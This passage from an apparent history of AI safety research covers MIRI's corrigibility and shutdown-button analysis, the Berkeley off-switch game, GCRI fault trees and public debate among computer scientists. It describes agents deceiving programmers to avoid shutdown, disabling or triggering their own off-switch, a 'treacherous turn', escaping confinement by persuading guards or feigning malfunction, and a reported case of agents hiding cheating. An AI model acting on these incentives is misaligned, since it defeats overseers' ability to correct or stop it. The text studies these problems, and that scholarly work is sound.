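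An agent usually has to give up some value to deceive the programmers, which leaves them a little room for error in setting s. Suppose they will press the button with a probability of one half, and the agent can give up 1 unit of value on a deception that lowers this to one tenth. If s is 0, honesty is worth 5 on average and deception 8.1, so the agent deceives. If s is 10, honesty is worth 10 and deception only 9.1. The two are equal at s = 7.75. The less the agent has to give up, the closer this break-even point is to 10, so the programmers have to set s almost exactly right if the machine can fool people easily.

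The right number also changes. An agent that wins a lottery can expect more than 10 from carrying on, and a shutdown worth 10 is suddenly too little. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a variant of a method of Armstrong's that keeps recalculating the value of a shutdown. If N is the value of the normal job, S is the value of a proper shutdown and a is what the agent does beforehand, the method adds to S the correction

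f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The agent then expects exactly the same whether or not anybody presses the button.

An agent that doesn't care whether anybody presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and a version that stops the machines on command would give it 0.01 less normal value. It gains nothing from that version, so it writes the one without the stop command. Soares and colleagues prove the general case, that the agent will not give up even the smallest amount of normal value to prevent damage to its shutdown, however large, which breaks the fourth requirement.

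The correction can also give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction raises the pressed case to 10 as well. Building the arm is therefore worth more than watching the coin, and the agent builds it. A more powerful agent would have the same reason to get itself shut down after any piece of bad news.

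No design in the paper met all five requirements, and Soares and colleagues called the problem wide open. They used the button as a small model of correction in general and did not expect anyone to fit one to a real machine. They also acknowledged that a solution might require abandoning the idea of an agent maximising a utility function, on which their whole analysis is based.

### What the Berkeley group assumed differently

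In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit *Corrigibility* with an initial step towards formalising Omohundro's argument and describe their own model as similar in spirit. In the MIRI model, the agent knows its utility function, and a button press is just an event that may happen to it. The robot in the Berkeley model is unsure what the human wants. Because she presses the switch for a reason, a press gives the robot evidence about its plan, which a power cut caused by lightning would not.

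In the earlier off-switch example, waiting for a sensible human was worth 6 to the robot, and acting at once was worth 2. If the human is replaced by a device that cuts the power at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1, so the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this random version to the MIRI result, in which the agent can at best be made indifferent to being switched off.

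Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about goals and doubted that it would help. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, expecting that they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent is unsure what satisfies people but does not doubt the goal itself, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The Berkeley theorem avoids this objection by assuming that the robot's goal is the human's own utility and that the human judges that utility fairly well. The two papers differ on whether engineers could build that goal into a machine, and the Berkeley group left the effects of a mistaken model to future work. They also noted that a robot with some other way to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, learn it,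 and then decide for itself. Their paper therefore gives conditions under which the shutdown problem goes away, but it does not solve MIRI's version, in which the programmers may have got the goal wrong.

Even when their solution works, a robot that is more unsure than the evidence warrants is less useful, though it defers more readily. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

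Others then worked on the Berkeley version. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The paper grew out of a workshop in a series that MIRI supported, and the Australian Research Council partly funded it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is a later variant. Philosophers have explored the case where s is above 10. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) argues for AI systems whose goal is to be shut down, because shutdown is easier to define than most goals and because a system that escaped its makers' control would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone. *Corrigibility* raises a major challenge that Goldstein has to answer.

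The Berkeley group thanked the National Science Foundation, a US public research funder, for a fellowship and an award. This shows that a publicly funded academic could work on MIRI's problem, but not that a public agency had chosen to fund research on existential risk, because such grants support a person's wider programme.

### Prices for unproved statements

MIRI considered its next major result, *Logical Induction* (2016), more impressive than its older work. The paper is about how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims whose truth is not yet known. For example, if nobody has calculated a very distant digit of pi, 10 per cent is a reasonable probability that it is a 7. Standard probability theory requires the probability to be either 0 or 1, because it assumes that a reasoner has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. An AI system has the same kind of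 uncertainty when it has to predict the result of a long computation or the behaviour of a program it is still writing.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction through a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited money from it while risking only limited losses.

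Suppose a reasoner keeps paying 30 cents for shares that pay $1 if a claim of the form "this digit is a 7" is true, when only one in ten such claims is true. A trader who keeps selling it these shares will make an average of 20 cents on each, without limit. A logical inductor must not be exploitable in this way, so it has to move its price towards 10 cents, even though it has not calculated the digits. The MIRI team proved that an algorithm meeting this condition exists and that several desirable properties follow from the condition. For example, a logical inductor recognises patterns before it can prove them and comes to trust its own reasoning.

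Because the condition rules out only unlimited profits, a logical inductor can be badly wrong for a very long time. It is a standard for ideal reasoning, not a practical tool. The full paper came out as a preprint, and the short version appeared in the proceedings of a small conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge rather than those of a machine-learning conference.

### Eight outside reviewers and a grant

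Donors had found MIRI hard to judge, so in 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project paid for outside reviews. MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. *Corrigibility* was not among them. Seven computer science professors, one graduate student and four of the funder's technical advisers reviewed four of the results. The advisers included Amodei and Olah, who led the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. One of the funder's staff also spent about 100 hours studying whether MIRI's agenda mattered for safety.

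Open Philanthropy wrote that the reviewers on the whole found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They made an exception for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that proves things about its own reasoning, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. That paper was also the only one of the five that had appeared in academic conference proceedings. It had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy could hardly find anyone with the right background.

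The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036. MIRI's own researchers have since come to expect something close to that. When MIRI polled most of them in autumn 2023, their median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away.

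Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 instead. It wanted to credit MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, keep some variety in a small field, and compensate MIRI for the time staff had spent on the review. It also worried that MIRI's odd and undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and had made some reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

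Open Philanthropy considered AI risk an outstanding cause and gave Russell's new centre at Berkeley about eleven times as much as it gave MIRI that same summer, so hostility to the subject does not explain this verdict. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence that the research was poor. But it would also mean that competent strangers could not tell from the papers whether the research was good, as academic publication requires.

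The funder changed its position within about a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced 3.75 million dollars over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. One reason was that Open Philanthropy had since made more grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The other was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher, which carried weight because the profession regarded the researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after hearing from its technical advisers. In 2019 it added 2,652,500 dollars over two years, this time through a committee on support for effective altruism, a movement that uses careful reasoning to decide how to do good. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of that movement.

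### Private by default

In November 2018, a year after the large grant, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would withhold each result unless it decided to release it, usually because it expected a specific gain in safety. By then MIRI had started a second line of research, seeking to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, with a method whose workings people could understand from the start.

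Soares described the purpose of the research as deconfusion, which he defined roughly as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a student today. He complained that AI had no venue for researchers to report becoming a little less confused, partly because such results tend to sound obvious once stated. He also admitted that his own academic papers poorly explained what he had been confused about.

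The other main reason was that publishing some ideas could be dangerous. Some safety ideas are like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors. It makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so publishing it is harmless. Other ideas might be like probability theory, which helped people invent programs that classify photographs. Soares thought that nobody could tell in advance which kind a new idea was. He reported that researchers who worried about this held back from having ideas at all, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone had agreed to share nothing outside.

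He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and show donors what they were paying for. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were of little use to practical scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's intuitions into equations. The comparison works better as an argument for publishing. Maxwell could build on Faraday's electrical experiments because Faraday had reported them in the Royal Society's journal for more than twenty years. MIRI's own history also supports publishing. The Berkeley group could rework the shutdown problem because MIRI had published it, and the review that brought in the 2017 grant was of a publicly available paper.

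Outsiders could not check MIRI's private work, which made the existing academic complaints harder to answer. MIRI already had little peer-reviewed research, and Open Philanthropy had criticised its limited contact with universities and its almost complete lack of practical experience in machine learning. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) described this distance from academia as a strength, because MIRI was doing mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. A low citation count would be a weaker complaint, because nobody can cite unpublished results and a very small field has few people who could cite the published ones.

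### From research to a campaign

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced in January 2024 that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research, though research would continue. Its two main reasons were that it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some staff had expected, and that it had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had thought.

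Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She wrote that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that building an academic consensus on the risks might achieve more in the short term than hoping for regulation. A commenter objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them thought in similar ways. Their failure might mean that alignment is extremely hard, as MIRI concluded, or that they shared a mistaken idea. The second explanation is difficult to rule out when most of the failed work is private.

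MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, last revised December 2025) gives the view of the institute's research scientists that smarter-than-human AI would cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone developed it this decade. The institute would not rule out such a system within a year or two and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. MIRI's communications plan (2024) aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview covered by IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), Soares put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50 per cent. He wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose systems but would allow specialised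 ones, such as those for cancer research. His figure is a personal estimate. *Corrigibility* shows that certain designs fail and *Logical Induction* shows that a certain kind of reasoner can exist, but neither paper gives or implies a probability of catastrophe.

### How far one case goes

The shutdown problem went from a private institute to a leading computer science department within about two years, which shows that academics could accept a question about existential risk from outsiders without having to accept their methods or forecasts. A single example cannot show what made this possible. Russell's standing may have mattered most, or his group's restatement of the problem in game theory that other computer scientists already knew, or the new money for safety research after 2015.

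MIRI's poor reviews are even harder to generalise from, because it differed from an ordinary research group in more than its focus on existential risk. It also avoided machine learning, published little through the usual channels and annoyed people. Any of these differences could explain a cool reception. The Berkeley centre is the closest comparison, since it shared MIRI's concern but had conventional methods and a famous professor. The same funder treated it far more generously, which suggests that method and standing mattered more than subject, though two organisations and one funder are a very small sample. The comparison stops being useful after 2018, because MIRI chose to keep its results private, so its short list of publications is not evidence that journals and conferences rejected its work.

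## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Roman Yampolskiy

MIRI built its own theory, which outsiders struggled to judge. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) studied the same danger with safety engineering methods that were already used on nuclear power stations, and it published in ordinary academic journals. Its work on AI is still AI safety in the narrow sense.

### A very small think tank

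Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a doctorate in geography, with a dissertation on climate change. The institute also works on nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, partly because a measure against one risk can make another worse. Baum (2015) explained in a question session on an online forum that GCRI used "global catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to existential risk.

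GCRI's core team never had more than five members, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Baum has been its only member since Barrett left for the US Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, and he considered closing the institute. He wrote that donors and colleagues preferred work on single risks, but took full responsibility for the size of the team. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of GCRI's funders, had given it nearly $450,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*. That is about an eighth of what Open Philanthropy promised MIRI in 2017 alone.

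### Yampolskiy's ties to the two institutes

Roman Yampolskiy is a tenured computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he runs a cybersecurity laboratory. He has had roles at both GCRI and MIRI, but sources give different dates for them. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that he was a fellow of MIRI in 2010, a research adviser to MIRI in 2012 and a research associate of GCRI in 2018. bepress's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a list of his honours, gives 2015 for both the GCRI role and a visiting fellowship at MIRI and a sister organisation.

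The GCRI role must have begun before 2018, because de Neufville (2017), writing for the institute in *April Newsletter*, already called him an associate. The two MIRI fellowships may have been separate visits. *Roman Yampolskiy*, an undated speaker's biography from Supercomputing Frontiers, describes him as holding roles at both institutes at once. A Lifeboat Foundation biography, which mentions interviews he gave in 2025, lists the MIRI role as past and the GCRI role as current.

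Yampolskiy's profile also lists the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security among his funders, but not which projects they funded. He also works on cybersecurity and on recognising people by their behaviour, so these agencies may not have funded any safety research.

### Safety engineering, and a survey of remedies

In 2011 Yampolskiy argued for what he called AI safety engineering over machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. His work on confinement takes the engineering approach. In a 2012 paper, he defined the problem as keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside without permission, even through covert channels. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) suggests cutting the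 machine off from the internet and putting it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. An engineer can work on confinement without first settling what the machine ought to value. However, a clever machine might persuade a guard to let it out, or pretend to malfunction so that somebody switches the safeguards off.

Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala published *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of proposed remedies, in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* in 2015. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew heavily on it for their own list of five measures:

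1. **Review boards** would judge how risky a project is and could stop it or redirect its money, as a US health department board does for dangerous biomedical research. They might misjudge a project, and they would miss secret ones.
2. **Encouraging safety research** could mean paying for it or cultivating a sense of responsibility among researchers. It needs no official body, but without one it may have less effect.
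3. **Enhancing people**, for example with brain implants, might help them keep up with AI. Enhanced people could also build dangerous AI, and the technology may arrive too late.
4. **Confinement** restricts what the machine can do to the outside world.
5. **Enforcement** uses some AI systems to stop others from taking over, so the enforcers must be both able and willing to do it.

Baum argued in a separate paper that AI researchers respond better to measures that fit their own norms and motives than to outside pressure. The reception of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits his view, since the paper offered machine-learning researchers experiments of a kind they already ran. But measures that fit researchers' motives cannot stop someone who wants to go ahead anyway, while outside pressure from a review board with power over funding might. Baum also proposed reconciling people who worry about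 present harms from AI with those who worry about long-term ones. Later studies of co-authorship have measured the separation between these two camps.

### Six conditions for a catastrophe

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. The accident is at the top, and below it are the events that could cause it, joined by gates. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.5, an AND gate gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and an OR gate gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that engineers in the nuclear industry developed the method partly to find the smallest combinations of faults sufficient to cause a failure.

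Barrett and Baum put a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence at the top of their tree. They considered only one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it could dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

1. A superintelligence that arises by self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
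4. People fail to make its goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nobody deters it from acting on them.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The probability of the catastrophe is

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆,

where each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions already hold.

The tree then divides three of these conditions further: someone builds a seed AI, containment fails, and people fail to make the AI's goals safe. One way to get a seed AI is to copy a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins these steps. An OR gate joins this route to others, such as building a program that is worse than people at most things but unusually good at AI research. A project can fail to make the goals safe because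 nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the programmers make an error, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason.

The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate greatly affects the result, and Barrett and Baum were not always sure which to use. They listed four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before launch: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, openness to later training, and anything else. Any one of these might be enough, or all four might be necessary. If each fails independently with a probability of 0.5, the probability of disaster is about 6 per cent if any one is enough and 94 per cent if all four are necessary. Barrett and Baum labelled this gate "AND/OR?" and called it one of the key uncertainties. They also described another gate inconsistently. In one sentence of the paper, containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or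 the later barriers fail, but in the next sentence it fails only if both do. The second version must be right, because a machine that is still behind a barrier has not gained control.

In their model, Barrett and Baum assumed that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe, though they called this assumption contestable and did not commit themselves to it. Their tree therefore leaves out existential catastrophes that consist only of a permanent loss of control. It also contains no probabilities, because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research.

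### Bostrom and Goertzel in numbers

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy added probabilities the following year to compare Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who had criticised *Superintelligence*. They picked out three disagreements between the two.

Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought a machine less intelligent than people would give itself away, because a web of lies quickly becomes too complicated to maintain. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble". This first disagreement affects P₃, because people can contain an AI more easily if they notice its bad values early. The second, over P₄, is about how hard it is to teach a machine human values. The third, over P₅, is about what a superintelligence would do with bad values. Bostrom expected it to protect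 whatever goals it had, while Goertzel thought nearly all such minds might end up with the same values, perhaps including joy, growth and choice. He allowed that people today might find those values abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and then divided the weight between Bostrom and Goertzel. They set P₁, P₂ and P₆ to 1.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value |
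|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₃: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| P₄: people fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| P₅: the AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

Bostrom's column multiplies to 0.51 and Goertzel's to 0.1. The weighted values give 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25.

In this model, P₄, whether people can teach a machine human values, accounts for more of the gap between Goertzel and Bostrom than either P₃, whether the machine could fool them, or P₅, whether it would correct itself. Replacing only Goertzel's P₄ with Bostrom's raises the result from 0.1 to 0.225. Replacing only P₅ raises it to 0.19, and replacing only P₃ raises it to 0.12.

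The result depends even more on P₂, the chance that somebody builds a self-improving seed AI, which the two men were not arguing about. Baum and colleagues set P₂ to 1 for convenience, though they thought the true value was far below 1. If it is one in ten, the result falls from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent. GCRI's 2017 and 2020 surveys of projects trying to build artificial general intelligence are relevant to P₂, but a count of projects doesn't show how likely any of them is to succeed.

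Baum and colleagues inferred the probabilities in the table from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings, with little effort by their own account, and warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Goertzel, who had earlier written a paper with Baum, commented on a draft; the acknowledgements do not mention Bostrom. Baum and colleagues remarked that the two men would seem to agree that superintelligence is a major risk, since even a probability of 0.1 is very high. That agreement depends on the inferred numbers and on treating three of the six conditions as certain.

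### Are these just numbers on guesses?

People in AI circles use "p(doom)" for their personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers on technology and the environment, objects to claims about catastrophe that only seem precise. Multiplying guesses can make this false precision worse, because the errors can compound while a result such as 0.25 still looks like a measurement. If three estimates are each too high by a factor of two, their product is too high by a factor of eight.

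Baum and colleagues answered that readers would learn more from the details of the analysis than from the resulting numbers. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay similarly recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the calculations carefully. A fault tree makes this possible. Someone who disagrees with the 25 per cent can point to the condition they reject, which they can't do with a single figure given in an interview.

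The dispute over AI deception shows the method's uses and limits. In 2017 Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because AI systems were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. According to the *Breakthrough Journal* essay, the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 communicated surreptitiously and covered up their cheating. People caught them, which fits the sordid stumble, but the agents had started hiding things while still far from able to take over the world. If a reader therefore raises the weight on Bostrom from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall result rises only from 0.25 to 0.29, because Baum and colleagues had already decided that the whole dispute about deception should change P₃ by no more than 0.1. Anyone who thinks a deceptive machine could defeat most forms of containment should reject that limit, which is stated in a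 short passage of the paper but can't be seen in the final number.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses risk analysis to criticise warnings of extinction. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. The exposure is enormous if it includes everyone who might live before the sun burns out, but he complains that "AI" is far too vague a name for a hazard. Barrett and Baum's tree partly meets this complaint, because it specifies a self-improving system, a failure of containment and unsafe goals. It does not cover an AI catastrophe without a self-improving seed AI.

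The method has been less useful for making decisions, which was its main purpose. Baum and colleagues used it to examine how tightly to confine an AI. Bostrom had proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, while Goertzel thought an AI would be safer if it dealt with many people. Strict confinement should lower P₃ but may raise P₄, because a machine that meets few people has less chance to learn their values. If confinement lowered P₃ from 0.51 to 0.40, it would reduce the overall risk only if P₄ stayed below about 0.70. Nobody knows how either probability depends on confinement, so the model describes the trade-off but does not resolve it. Nine years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found analyses of catastrophic AI risk difficult to use directly for choosing between safeguards or setting limits on risk.

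Some of GCRI's later work avoids overall probabilities. In a paper for the journal *Risk Analysis*, Baum compared large language models with a list of characteristics that an AI might need to take over the world. He concluded that the models of the time fell short and that people should monitor later ones against the same criteria. Other researchers can check such a claim more easily than a probability of 0.25.

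### How far the work reached computer science

GCRI had less trouble than MIRI getting past journal referees. The fault-tree paper appeared in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, and the paper on Bostrom and Goertzel in *Informatica*, a computing journal. By 2017, then, editors and referees in computing were willing to accept work on existential risk. But the second paper was in a special issue on superintelligence, so its referees may have been more sympathetic than most. The Future of Life Institute, which had run the 2015 grant programme, helped pay for both papers.

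Most of the known readers already belonged to the existential-risk community. Barrett and Baum thanked Soares, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, among others, for comments on their draft. *Seth Baum*, published by the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists a peer-reviewed reply to Baum on how to assess existential risks. SJ Beard, one of the reply's three authors, was also an editor of the book that contains Burden and colleagues' history. The risk-analysis route is easy to overlook even within that community. Burden and colleagues' account of 2000 to 2014 concentrates on Yudkowsky and Bostrom and discusses neither GCRI nor Yampolskiy.

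Yampolskiy describes his early papers on safety engineering and confinement as seminal and very well cited. He is not a neutral judge of his own work, and a citation count would not show whether the citations came from mainstream computer scientists or fellow safety researchers. In March 2021, the description of *Superintelligence and Consciousness*, a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with him, still included the question of why academics and computer scientists were not more worried. He has since found a much larger audience outside the university. According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, one of his 2025 interviews has had more than 11 million views on YouTube.

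The three men's careers do not show computer science departments taking up risk analysis. Yampolskiy already had his university post when he began working with GCRI. Barrett applied his expertise at a government centre that manages risks to national infrastructure. Baum still runs the institute, and his *Updates* (2026) list short commentaries and videos on subjects from aircraft contrails to government bailouts for AI companies.

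## What computer scientists have argued in public since 2016

Other computer scientists had been arguing about AI risk in books, open letters and newspapers for years before Yampolskiy reached millions of viewers. Nearly all of this argument concerns AI existential safety, the narrow sense of AI safety. Public argument shows which positions researchers will put their names to and the reasons they give, but it is a poor guide to what most of their colleagues think, because people who write about a subject tend to feel strongly about it.

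### Russell and the missing variable

Stuart Russell made his case to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He starts from the fault in Wiener's bottle factory, an objective that leaves out something people care about. He argues that a machine will sacrifice whatever was left out if doing so raises its score, and that a more capable machine will sacrifice more.

Suppose a landowner has 50 hectares of crops and 50 of forest. She needs both, so the land's value to her is roughly the product of the two areas, or 2,500. She tells a machine to increase the crops and forgets to mention the forest. A weak machine that can convert only 5 hectares leaves her with 55 × 45, or 2,475. She has lost 1 per cent of the value, but the trial looks like a success because her crops have grown by a tenth. A machine that can convert all the land, given the same flawed instructions, leaves her with 100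 × 0, or zero.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued with Russell about this on Facebook in October 2019. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had just written in *Scientific American* that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. Russell replied that a machine could resist being switched off without such an urge, much as Omohundro had argued about the chess robot. LeCun thought that designers would add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared, much as a society passes new laws, and that only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to do this.

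LeCun's answer works for the weak machine, because the landowner can notice that 5 hectares of trees are gone and change its instructions to protect the forest. His answer fails if the machine clears everything before she looks, or if it has a reason to stop her from changing its instructions, as in MIRI's shutdown problem. He and Russell therefore disagree mostly about whether people will still be able to notice and reverse mistakes as machines improve.

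Russell told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that a future AI could spread new pathogens or hack into the systems that warn of nuclear attack, in an interview printed by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. He stressed that these fears are not about current systems, and that human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two. He added that chimpanzees could not explain how people might wipe them out. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of how AI could wipe out humanity, but it does not show how likely that is.

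### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. All three had played down the danger in the years after *Superintelligence*, but Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023.

Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. His main reason was that digital neural networks can share what they learn far faster than people can. Thousands of copies of one network can each study different material and then share the changes to their connections, so every copy knows what all of them have learned. People have to pass on what they know by talking and writing. This suggests that machines could come to know much more than people, but it does not show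 that they would do anything dangerous with the knowledge. To show that, Hinton also needs an argument like Russell's.

Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He later wrote that the obstacle to taking the risks seriously had been partly psychological, since researchers do not easily accept that their life's work may do harm. In May 2024 he, Hinton, Russell and 22 others published a warning in *Science* about extreme risks from AI. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI.

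A scientist who publicly changes his mind gives stronger evidence than one who repeats an opinion, because he has to admit a mistake. But LeCun watched the same systems improve and did not change his mind, so the opinions of eminent people do not settle the question.

LeCun argues that present methods will not lead to human-level machines. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back on course, then an answer of n tokens stays right with probability

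P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is about 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. LeCun concluded that AI needs other designs, which learn how the physical world works and plan within limits that their makers build in. He compared asking now how to make those designs safe to asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe.

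The formula's assumption that a model cannot notice and repair its own errors has held up badly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. In 2023 the limit was tasks of a few seconds. LeCun may still be right that text alone will not teach a machine to handle the physical world. His jet engine comparison is weaker, because engineers made jets safe partly by learning from engines that failed, and Russell fears a failure that nobody can learn from.

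TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will receive all their information through AI. On that view, the worst harm could come from a few companies or governments keeping strict control of AI.

### One sentence and about 690 names

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it by the day of its release. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the snow-and-fog benchmark.

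The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives each signatory's post and sorts nearly all of them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A hand count of the list as it stood in October 2024 gives about 690 names:

| Label and employer | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AI Scientists at universities or public institutes | 160 |
| AI Scientists at companies | 130 |
| AI Scientists with posts at both | 8 |
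| AI Scientists elsewhere, such as non-profits | 12 |
| Other Notable Figures | 375 |

The list's labels are loose. Its "AI scientists" include a director of marketing science at Meta, and its "other notable figures" include the musician Grimes, an Apollo astronaut and Mehran Sahami, who chaired Stanford's computer science department. The list therefore supports only a rough figure of 160 or more academics in AI and nearby subjects.

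The signatories include Russell, his co-author Norvig, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, also signed. Yudkowsky, Soares, Omohundro and Yampolskiy signed too, but they had been saying the same thing for a decade or more, so their signatures are not evidence of a change in the profession's views.

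A signature shows that a person was willing to be publicly associated with a claim, but not that the claim is true or even that the signatory believes the most alarming version of it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed and then explained on his blog that he did not think AI would cause human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and overlooked the word "extinction". The sentence also gives no probability. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could sign sincerely, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

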